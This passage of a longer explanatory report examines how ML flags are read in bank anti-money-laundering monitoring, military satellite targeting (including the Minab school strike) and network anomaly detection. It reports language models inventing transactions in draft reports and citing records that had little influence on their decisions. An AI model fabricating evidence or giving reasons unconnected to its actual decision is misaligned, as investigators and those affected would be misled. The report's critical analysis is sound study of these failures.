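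Banks therefore tend to measure what they can see, such as the share of alerts that end in a report. Defensive filing makes this number misleading. Suppose that 10 out of 100 alerts concern real launderers, and investigators report 40 to be safe, including those 10. The bank records a success rate of 40%, although only 10% of the model's alerts were correct. If the bank trains its next model on those 40 reports, three-quarters of its examples of laundering will be innocent customers, and the model will learn to flag whatever investigators tend to report.

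Project Hertha tested a feedback loop in which banks investigated the payment system's alerts and sent back the results. Payment Expert (2025) reported that without regular feedback, the system performed worse and produced more false positives. Real investigators can send back their conclusions in the same way, but these are often guesses unless the authorities confirm them.

Missed crimes are even harder to learn from, because no one opens a file on them. To look for them, some banks try a slightly lower threshold and check the extra payments the model flags. If the bank lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.72, it would examine payments that scored just below 0.8, but it would still miss a scheme that scored 0.1. The Wolfsberg Group considers such small adjustments unlikely to improve detection much. It suggests testing entirely different models and studying cases that came to light in other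 ways, such as through branch staff or court orders from the police.

Regulators have to guess at missed crime too. AUSTRAC found that 98% of Australian wealth management businesses filed no reports in 2025, and that three firms filed nearly two-thirds of the industry's total. It inferred that many firms lacked adequate systems. That is reasonable for an industry exposed to many kinds of laundering, but the number of reports can't show how much crime the firms that filed none missed.

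### The banks' case for moving beyond rules

The Wolfsberg Group's 2024 statement argued that the growing volume of reports wasn't producing a proportionate benefit, and that banks should focus on useful information instead of covering every conceivable warning sign. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published in August 2025, recommended making this change by combining rules, models trained on past cases, and anomaly detection. It also asked supervisors and bank managers to accept that a new system may miss some activity the old one would have reported.

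This makes sense if the missed reports were worthless, but without feedback the bank has trouble telling which ones were. Where feedback is lacking, the 2024 statement suggests judging a report by signs such as how complex the investigation was, whether it uncovered a network, and whether the report concerns an official priority. These signs can mislead, because an investigator could spend weeks mapping the companies of an innocent family business and produce a report that scores well on all three.

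Part II also argues that an imperfect model may be worth running if it finds crimes the bank would otherwise miss, and that banks should validate such models less heavily than those that measure financial risk. Lighter validation would save the group's members money, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The argument is stronger when the model only adds leads for investigators to check than when a flag leads to a blocked payment. Part II defines model risk in terms of harm to the bank, so the importer's losses count only if they also hurt the bank.

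Even so, the Wolfsberg Group says that investigators always need to know why an alert appeared. It acknowledges that a rule gives the analyst a clear trigger, while a more advanced system responds to "a confluence of factors and trends". It suggests showing investigators which features influenced the score and which known risks those features relate to.

Banks have found this difficult. Brian Baral of the consulting firm Genpact told American Banker that banks and regulators disagreed about what counts as adequate documentation, especially for models that keep changing as they learn. Featurespace, which sells monitoring software, said its products attach weights to factors such as the amount and frequency of payments. Even if the weights are accurate, a large sum that quickly leaves an account for a new recipient could come from laundering or from the sale of a warehouse.

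### Language models that write the reasons

Part II proposes that large language models could summarize the signals behind an alert for the investigator and suggest what to do next. Other developers use them to draft the report itself. These drafts can save time but can also make a weak case look strong.

Naik and colleagues, who were building such a tool, first gave raw case data to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases. For cases with several suspects and long payment histories, the models invented transactions and interactions, even when instructed not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts cancelled out the time saved. The models are now old, and the researchers didn't report how often each error occurred, so the test doesn't show how common these errors are today.

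Naik and colleagues' own system divides the work among several AI agents, including one that checks drafts against the case data. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated it an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for saving time. The researchers converted the second rating into a percentage and concluded that the system saves investigators around 61% of their time. But they didn't report timing the investigators, and 3.06 is barely above the middle of a 1-to-5 scale. By the same conversion, the worst possible rating, 1, would count as a 20% saving. The ratings also don't show how many false statements the investigators overlooked.

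Torres and colleagues measured whether a language model's reasons had any basis in the records. Their models decided which alerts to escalate and had to cite evidence for each decision. When a language model worked from only an alert summary and some transactions, 62% of its citations referred to records that existed. In 54% of its sentences, the cited record contained the names or numbers in the sentence. When the researchers supplied a wider set of records and a program rejected invalid citations, these figures rose to 96% and 83%. Some of the difference arose because the first model had less material to cite.

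A model can cite a real record that had no bearing on its decision. To test this, the researchers removed a record that the model had cited as critical and checked whether the model stopped citing it and changed its reasoning accordingly. The model with 96% valid citations scored 0.57 out of 1 on this test. A version that also tried small changes to the facts of each case scored 0.76. An investigator who confirmed every citation could therefore still be reading reasons that had little influence on the recommendation.

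These tests also can't show whether the records justify a suspicion. The sentence "The importer sent $40,000 abroad within an hour, which suggests laundering" would pass the check on names and numbers, because the transaction record contains the amount.

The problem is harder when a language model explains another model's flag. The language model may have the score and the importer's file but not the calculation behind the score, so its explanation is a guess, much as the investigator's would be. It can also turn a file with little information into a full-page narrative, so the investigator may not notice how little there is to say, as she would if she wrote it herself.

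Investigators are supposed to catch such errors, but Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders have begun to worry that staff stop noticing mistakes because the AI is usually right. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. Karataev (2026) argued in an opinion piece, *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, that compliance increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence.

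Drafting tools also make it easier for banks to file reports just to protect themselves. AUSTRAC officials have urged several Australian banks to use AI more carefully, and reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*. Katie Miller, the agency's deputy chief executive, said it didn't want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports with a lot of data but little useful intelligence. She warned that banks might be filing in bulk to avoid penalties. AUSTRAC also criticises firms for filing nothing, which gives them a reason to file in bulk.

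### What the customer hears

The importer may find that the bank has delayed its payment, restricted its account or closed it. US law forbids the bank to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report or to reveal anything that would show one exists. A warning could help a criminal escape investigation or endanger the people who filed the report.

Banks had asked regulators how much they could say without breaking this rule. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators in September, says that the secrecy covers the report, not the facts behind it. A bank may discuss the date and amount of a payment, ask where the money came from, and say that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud. It may do so even if the customer could guess that a report exists.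 The statement doesn't change the law or require banks to give customers a reason.

Confidentiality therefore explains only part of a bank's silence. If nobody at the bank knows why the model gave the payment a score of 0.81, staff can tell the importer which payment caused concern but not why. Naming the payment would still help, because the importer could reply with a contract for the sale of its warehouse, which the bank won't see if it closes the account without asking. Part II of the Wolfsberg statement lists the ability to clarify activity with customers among its measures of a good monitoring system.

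American Banker reported that regulators typically didn't require banks to explain their fraud models, because regulators saw fraud detection as a way for banks to cut their own losses. But customers who lost their accounts over suspected fraud were demanding explanations.

France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, has proposed four levels of explanation for different audiences. Under its guidelines, customers need only the simplest, compliance staff need more, and auditors typically need enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Astrid Bertrand, writing for Télécom Paris, objected that the guidelines underestimate what the people affected need. She cited a Dutch ruling that individuals have a right to understand a model even when a human validates its recommendations.

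## What happens when a model marks a target in satellite imagery?

When a model marks an object in a satellite image, the military may attack it the same day, whereas a bank has weeks to look into a suspicious payment. In the US military's main targeting software, an operator can go from a marked object to an order to strike without switching programs. The model provides only a box around the object, a label and a confidence score. Even when all three are right, they don't show that attacking the object would be lawful.

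### From pixels to a box

A satellite image is stored as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. If each pixel covers a 30-centimetre square of ground, a missile launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide takes up 40 by 10 pixels, in an image that may be tens of thousands of pixels across. Software therefore cuts the image into tiles and passes each one to an object detector, usually a neural network trained on images in which people drew boxes around vehicles, aircraft or buildings and labelled them.

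The detector proposes many boxes for each tile and scores each box against every label it has learned. One box might get 0.72 for "missile launcher" and 0.20 for "fuel truck". The software gives each box its highest-scoring label and drops the box if that score is below the threshold. If the training images didn't include a type of vehicle, the detector will either leave it unboxed or label it as something it resembles.

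A single launcher often attracts several boxes. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes overlap:

overlap = area the boxes share / total area they cover together

If two boxes each measure 40 by 10 pixels and one is shifted 10 pixels lengthwise from the other, they share 300 pixels and together cover 500, so their overlap is 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the software treats them as the same object and keeps only the box with the higher score. It can therefore discard the box for one of two real launchers parked close together.

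Testers count a detection as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps enough with one that a person drew. An accuracy figure therefore depends on how much overlap the testers require and how specific the labels are. A detector that only has to find vehicles will score better than one that has to tell launchers from fuel trucks.

### From a box to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, which were collecting far more imagery than their analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, cites the satellite company Maxar, whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

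Maven's vision models search satellite images and drone video for objects of interest. Their detections go to the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir, which shows each potential target in a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

The platform combines these detections with other data on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Data relevant to a target can include radar, intercepted communications and documents. Large language models can then search thousands of detections for patterns.

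Combining sources strengthens a case only if they are independent. Suppose a detector marks a launcher, and an intercepted call also points to a missile unit at that spot. If each piece of evidence is ten times as probable when a unit is there as when it isn't, and the two are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 100. But if an analyst linked an ambiguous call to that spot only because the detector had already marked a launcher there, the ratio stays close to 10. On the map, both cases may look like two sources in agreement.

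After selecting a target, the user can compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

CSIS argues that the platform can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but its evidence is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS doesn't report how many targets the small team identified correctly. Moving detections by hand was slow, but it may have given more people a chance to notice a mistake.

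### What a correct detection leaves open

Even a detector that never made a mistake would identify only what kind of object is in the image. A launcher it marks might be a wreck or stand next to a crowded clinic. Before an attack, the law of armed conflict requires commanders to establish that the target is military and to weigh the likely harm to civilians, and much of the information they need isn't in the image.

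It is harder to tell from an image whether a building is a military target than whether a launcher is. A launcher's shape shows what it was built to do, but a barracks and a school can have the same walls and roof. Whether a building is a lawful target depends largely on how people are using it now, and that can change while the building looks the same from above. Suppose a detector put a box around a school and correctly labelled it "building". If the platform then matched the box to an old database entry that called the site a military base, the user would see a correctly detected building with a false description.

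A mark is even harder to check when the target is a person. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers' account is right, the label "militant" was a conclusion about a person's allegiance, which nobody could check by looking at an image.

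### How often the detectors are right

Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy was below 30%. These are the best-known figures on Maven's accuracy, and Military Times repeated them in 2026.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the testers counted. The 60% could be recall (the share of real targets the model found) or the share of detected objects it labeled correctly. Neither measures the false positive rate, which matters a lot when searching a whole country, where nearly everything in view is civilian.

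The comparison with human analysts also doesn't show how accurate an analyst and the model are together. If an analyst judges every marked object for herself, about 84% of the labels should end up correct, and the model only saves her the search. If she mostly accepts the model's suggestions, that share will fall towards 60%. She could do better than either alone, but only if she knew where the model tends to fail. If she looks only at the objects the model marked, she also can't catch the ones it missed.

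People who expect to be watched can also try to deceive image models. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

The experimental US Air Force model that was right only about 25% of the time rated its own confidence at 90%, Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One in 2021. The model was badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence didn't match how often it was right. A user who trusted the 90% figure would expect 10 errors in 100 detections and get about 75. Raising the confidence threshold is a poor remedy because the model's wrong answers also have high scores. Simpson called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

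Both sets of figures describe earlier models, and today's may be much better. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no error rates. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced computer-vision models for Maven, announced a pilot scheme in 2024 to accredit such models against a common standard. Accreditation could give analysts evidence beyond the supplier's own claims. But without published scores, outsiders can't tell how often an accredited model is wrong, or in what weather.

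The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, uses AI both to operate them and to analyse what they collect. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office* reported a speech that Chris Scolese, then the agency's outgoing director, gave to an industry conference in May 2026. He said that checking the AI that operates satellites is "relatively easy", because staff can run tests to confirm the outcome, but that analysis is harder to test because it combines several kinds of data, often in real time. He concluded that the agency has to "look inside the black box" and understand how a model reached its prediction.

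Scolese is right that the two tasks differ. If software points a satellite at the wrong place, the operators will soon find out, but if it wrongly reports a missile unit in a forest, there may be nobody on the ground to correct it. His conclusion fits some parts of the work better than others. An agency can test a detector without understanding the network, by using last year's images of places where it has since learned what was there. Testing a judgement that draws on dozens of sources is much harder, because the same combination may never come up again. But even knowing exactly how a model used its sources wouldn't show that the sources were true.

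### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. By 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and other outlets were reporting that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. AP (2026) reconstructed the strike in July and described it as the deadliest reported in the war.

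Counts of the dead differ. In March, The Intercept reported at least 175 and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165. In early April, the general prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) listed them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg has counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead in total, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children.

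The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Guard still had a naval installation less than 100 yards away. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016, and that Google Earth images showed a play area as early as 2017. The school also had its own website. The US military's targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

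At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, so the old label stayed in place. This account comes from officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, cited in a September 2026 Bloomberg report that The New Indian Express summarised. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives the same account from a Los Angeles Times article, but that article also seems to draw on Bloomberg's reporting, so the two may not be independent. The Decoder adds that the main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, and that an automated replacement is years behind schedule.

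The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. But even images from about 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, which were all there by 2017. Either nobody looked closely at the images, or those who did mistook the site for part of a military base because it was recorded that way.

### Why the reviews didn't catch the error

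The strike at Minab went through several human reviews. Albergotti (2026) described the usual procedure in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, after speaking to former military officials. The compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance. It was probably on a list that the US has built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare new and old satellite images in detail. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab.

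When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are also supposed to verify it with imagery or data from the NGA, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article in the Oman Observer. Commanders can order a formal vetting of the intelligence behind a target, but this is optional, and The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether they did so. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

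Bloomberg reported that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If 1,000 targets went through a final 48-hour review, ten teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each. That is long enough to confirm that a building stands at the listed coordinates, but probably not to reconstruct the history of every site.

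Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm might have asked different questions, but it had shrunk from ten people to one. According to Bloomberg, no one on the team reviewed the site before the strike.

The officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military label stayed high as the target passed from intelligence staff and imagery specialists to lawyers and commanders. Each of them could take the earlier approvals as further evidence that the label was right. But if they all relied on the same database entry, their agreement added little evidence beyond that entry. Even a lawyer who applies the law correctly can approve an attack on a school if the database lists it as a Revolutionary Guard base.

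### What part Maven played

The US military used Maven to plan the opening strikes, but no public evidence shows that a classifier chose the school. According to published accounts, the military's records already listed the site under the wrong label.

News reports differ on how much the software did with those records. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. The Decoder wrote that Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets. Some of this disagreement may be a difference in wording. Software that ranks known sites by importance could be said to "suggest" the ones at the top, even though people put every site on the list.

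Military Times also wrote that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes. Nobody has reported that it drafted one for Minab, but if it did, the text would presumably have repeated the false label.

Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They thought that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that a simple internet search could have prevented it. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. The sources also said that the military currently uses AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on file.

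Six months later, Bloomberg reported that the investigators had named overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery among the causes. Some military personnel had expected Maven to detect when the intelligence behind a target was old or inconsistent. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed at Minab.

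These accounts can be reconciled. Analysts may have left a false label in the database, as Semafor reported, and the staff who later used it may have trusted the software to catch such errors, as Bloomberg reported. If Palantir's statement is accurate, those staff would have been relying on Maven for a check it wasn't meant to perform. Overreliance is also a human error, but it depends on what users believe the software does.

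None of the accounts is conclusive. Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, long before the investigation was complete, and his sources' claim that AI would have done better is an untested guess. Bloomberg's sources knew the investigation's findings but spoke anonymously about a document that outsiders can't read. Palantir has an interest in who gets blamed.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its report. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. News outlets had reported no release by early December. A UN-backed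 mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, according to *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times.

The evidence so far suggests that the fault at Minab was a label whose origin and age nobody properly checked. Knowing how Maven ranked its targets would have helped the reviewers little, because the ranking could have been sensible for the naval base described in the record. The reviewers needed to know who had labeled the site a base, when they did so, and what they had seen.

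Bloomberg reported that Palantir has since developed features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for information that could rule it out. Whether these features would have saved the school depends on which data they can search. The 2019 note was in a separate system, so software that searched only the main database would have found nothing in the record to contradict the label.

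## What happens when a model marks network traffic as an attack?

Image detectors depend on labelled examples, but a security team may worry most about an attack nobody has seen yet. Anomaly detection can flag such an attack without examples if it differs from the network's past traffic. The flag can show that the traffic is unusual, but people may conclude much more from it, especially if the software displays it under a heading like "data theft". Some systems also act on a flag before anyone has read it.

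### How a detector learns what is normal

Suppose a manufacturer's file server sends the day's changed files to a backup company every night. For several weeks, a detector records the volume and duration of each connection, the two features Sommer and Paxson (2010) used to illustrate anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World*. The average connection carries 20 gigabytes and lasts 40 minutes, with standard deviations of 5 gigabytes and 10 minutes.

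One night the server sends 30 gigabytes in 20 minutes. The volume is two standard deviations above average and the duration two below. Neither is remarkable by itself, since a departure that large happens about one night in 20 if the values follow a bell curve. The combination is much stranger, because bigger backups normally take longer. A detector can take this into account by measuring the distance from normal as follows:

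distance² = (v² − 2rvt + t²) / (1 − r²)

Here v and t are how many standard deviations the volume and time are from their averages, and r is the correlation between volume and time. If r is 0.9, the fast transfer has a distance of about 8.9. If the same 30 gigabytes had taken 60 minutes, the distance would be about 2.1. With a threshold of 4, the detector would flag only the first transfer.

Anyone can follow this calculation with two features, but a detector may use a hundred. One kind of neural network, the autoencoder, compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. After training on normal traffic, it rebuilds normal records well and strange ones badly, so the score is the total error:

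score = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

Each x is a feature of the real record and each x̂ is the network's reconstruction of it. An analyst can see which features have the largest errors. But the network reconstructs all the features together, so an odd value in one can cause a large error in another.

### Why unusual traffic may be harmless

Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detection despite its popularity with researchers, when machine learning had succeeded in tasks like filtering spam and recommending products. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. They also pointed out that traffic varies enormously within a single network, even over short periods, so there may be no stable "normal" to compare it with.

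Their most important objection is that finding an anomaly doesn't tell the network's operator what it means, a problem they called the semantic gap. Anomaly detection assumes that attacks look unusual, but even if they do, unusual traffic isn't necessarily an attack. Whether it is harmful also depends on local policy, since a university may tolerate file sharing that a bank forbids. An operator who learns only that some traffic is abnormal still has to work out what happened and whether it matters.

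Methods have improved a lot since 2010, but describing past traffic more accurately wouldn't close this gap, because the missing information isn't in the traffic. Sommer and Paxson recommended aiming a detector at a narrow, well-understood threat, so that an anomaly already suggests what may be wrong.

Suppose the manufacturer's server now sends 200 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m., which is 36 standard deviations above its average. The company may have changed backup suppliers, and the first backup to the new one copies everything. It may be moving files to a firm it has bought. Or an intruder may be stealing its designs. The detector gives all three transfers the same score if their volume, duration and destination are the same.

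A security analyst told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (*99% False Positives*, 2022) about a real case of this kind, involving a large outgoing connection from a customer to another company. The analysts spent time investigating before they checked whether the two companies did business together and found that the customer had recently bought the other one.

A higher score would not have helped much. If innocent transfers like this outnumber thefts by 20 to 1, and the detector flags all of both, the probability of theft after a flag is 1 in 21, or about 5%. That holds even for a transfer 360 standard deviations above average, unless thefts tend to be larger than migrations. The score measures how much the transfer differs from an ordinary night's backup, but the analyst needs to tell a theft from a migration. A thief who copies one gigabyte a night might well get a lower score than a migration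 or a large theft.

### From an unusual transfer to a culprit and a motive

An alarm that reads "data theft by an organised criminal group" combines four claims, but the detector has evidence for only one of them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Did the detector have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer is unusual | Records of the server's past traffic | Yes |
| The transfer is hostile | Whether anyone had permission to make it, and why they did | No |
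| A particular group did it | Evidence linking people to the machines and accounts involved | No |
| The group wants money | What it did with the files, or what it said about them | No |

Whether an action was permitted is a separate question from whether it was hostile. An employee who copies files to a private account to work on at home may be breaking the rules without meaning any harm. A security tester hired by the manufacturer may do exactly what a thief would do, with the directors' consent.

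Even if the analyst establishes that the transfer was a theft, investigators have little evidence for attribution, the work of finding out who was responsible. The destination address identifies a machine, but the thief may have rented it under a false name or taken it over from a business that knows nothing about the theft. The account that started the transfer may belong to an accountant whose password someone stole. Investigators might need evidence that never passed through the detector, such as a hosting company's rental records, login histories, copies of the attacker's software, evidence from other victims, or information from an informant.

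Even good evidence of this sort may not establish who was responsible. Suppose investigators find a tool that one known group uses in 80% of its thefts and other thieves use in 20% of theirs, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the group commits 1 in 20 thefts of this kind, the odds that it committed this one rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. More independent evidence can raise this probability, but a second tool adds little if everyone who uses the first one downloads both together. Attackers can also deliberately leave misleading traces.

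The motive is another separate question, because a competitor, a foreign government and an extortionist might all copy the same designs. A ransom demand would be evidence of extortion, but it would arrive after the alarm.

One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that some malware signatures, the patterns that security products use to recognise malicious software, cover only part of what a program does. Analysts who see the alarm are unsure which malware set it off, so they can hardly work out from the alarm who sent it.

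### How analysts deal with their alarms

In many organisations, alarms go to a security operations centre, a team that watches networks for signs of attack. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres, then interviewed 21 in seven centres, five of which were in the UK. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives and two disagreed. Respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked at large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts, so each analyst had more than 5,000 a day on average.

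The "99%" in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who said that 99% of his centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". He made the remark without measuring the rate, though his figure is close to the one calculated earlier for a bank searching for rare crimes. Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

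The interviews also showed that analysts used "false positive" for two things. One was a false alarm, in which the tool reports something that didn't happen. The other was what one analyst called a benign trigger, in which the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect, but there is a legitimate reason for it. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java on hundreds of computers whose owner knows about it and has decided to keep it. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

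The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers affects how people judge a tool. Suppose 100 alarms consist of one attack, nine false alarms and 90 benign triggers. The vendor can say that the tool was right 91 times, even though only one alarm was useful to the analyst. The gap may be even wider for anomaly detectors. A flag on the manufacturer's migration is correct in the sense that the transfer was unusual, so better detection of unusual traffic wouldn't prevent the flag.

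Analysts often ruled out an attack by using facts about the organisation. Analysts at one centre saw a surge of ICMP traffic, the messages that computers use to test connections and report errors. The networking team sat next to them but couldn't explain it. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the analysts. Another analyst described being misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays, because he hadn't considered that working weeks differ between countries.

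Several analysts complained about tools that gave no reason for an alarm, or only a one-sentence description. One said he couldn't have "really high respect" for such alarms. Another said he couldn't confirm whether anything bad had happened without seeing the content that had matched a signature. But these complaints were mostly about commercial tools with secret rules, not machine learning. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on it.

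Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine learning tools, which 14 of them had used or designed. Most participants were more concerned about whether the tools were right than about the lack of explanations, which researchers often assume is what deters security teams. They thought machine learning could find subtle patterns that no one would think to write a rule for, but that it raised too many false positives. Ten used it alongside rules.

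Participants said they would abandon a tool that raised too many false positives, but they were more tolerant of missed attacks because every tool misses some and another tool might catch them. This may be sensible, but it also reflects which errors they can see. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time the same day, while a missed attack may never be discovered, so a team that chooses tools by experience will tend to favour those that raise few alarms.

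Explanations still mattered to them. One manager compared a machine learning alarm to a car's "check engine light", which tells the driver that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Alarms from rules weren't always clearer, because the person reading the alarm often hadn't written the rule. The same manager said that when an alarm puzzled his staff, they first looked for whoever wrote the rule and asked what it meant, which they couldn't do with a machine learning alarm.

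Both studies relied on what people said about their work, and neither sample was random. Seven of Mink and colleagues' participants were managers and only two were security analysts. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that staff in security operations centres did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues' distinction might explain some of the disagreement if staff in the earlier study didn't count benign triggers as errors.

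*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of one security operations centre on real alarms from their own workplace, asking whether each was a true security problem and why. The analysts were right 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification. The percentage is only a rough guide because it comes from 12 people at one centre. It also depends on the mix of alarms, since someone who dismissed every alarm would score 83% if 83% of them were false.

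If the finding holds elsewhere, a model that gives no reasons is more like a human colleague than it seems. Analysts who have watched a network for years may recognise harmless traffic without being able to say how. Their judgement can be good enough to close an alarm, but the next shift has no reasoning to check.

A language model that sorts alarms may have the opposite problem, since it can produce a fluent justification for any decision. The reasons it gives may have had little influence on its recommendation, as in Torres and colleagues' test on bank alerts. A language model also depends on what people have written down. If the manufacturer's purchase of another firm isn't in any record the model can search, the model can't connect the purchase with the 200 gigabytes.

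### When the flag triggers a block

Security software can also cut off a connection, delete a file or withhold an email without waiting for an analyst. An immediate block could save most of the manufacturer's designs if the transfer is a theft, but it interrupts legitimate work if the transfer is a migration.

Suppose p is the probability of theft, L is the loss that a block would prevent, and C is the cost of blocking a legitimate transfer. On average, blocking is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

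p > C / (C + L)

With a loss of $500,000 and an interruption that costs $5,000, blocking makes sense if the probability of theft is above about 1%. The 5% from the earlier example is enough, even though 20 out of 21 blocks would be mistakes. If the block also stopped a production line and cost $100,000, the probability would have to be above about 17%, and the company should send the alarm to an analyst instead. An anomaly score such as "36 standard deviations" isn't a probability of theft, so a company that blocks everything above a certain score is guessing at that probability unless it has kept track of how earlier flags turned out.

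Blocking can make this record harder to keep. When software stops a transfer before an analyst investigates, the company loses some of the evidence that might have shown what the transfer was for. It may also count the block as a success because no theft followed.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security operations centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because their tools raise so many false positives. One manager told Mink and colleagues that he wanted "a human to be the final button pusher", although his experience was with rules, not machine learning.

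Leaving the response to people can also do harm. In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. The company had installed a $1.6 million detection system a few months earlier, and the system raised an alarm about the attackers' malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off.

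Email filters already act automatically on a huge scale, and two incidents in 2025 involving Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, show how they can go wrong. From 22 to 24 April, a machine learning model flagged legitimate emails as spam, particularly those with links to Adobe's websites, as TechRadar reported in *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. On 25 April, users began to find that a model was also flagging legitimate emails from Gmail accounts as spam.

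Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* says the Gmail messages went to the junk folder. Borncity's *Exchange Online* (2025) says at one point that they were quarantined, but mentions the junk folder when describing Microsoft's workaround, so the junk folder seems more likely. Recipients can usually check their junk folder themselves, but they may need an administrator to release a quarantined message.

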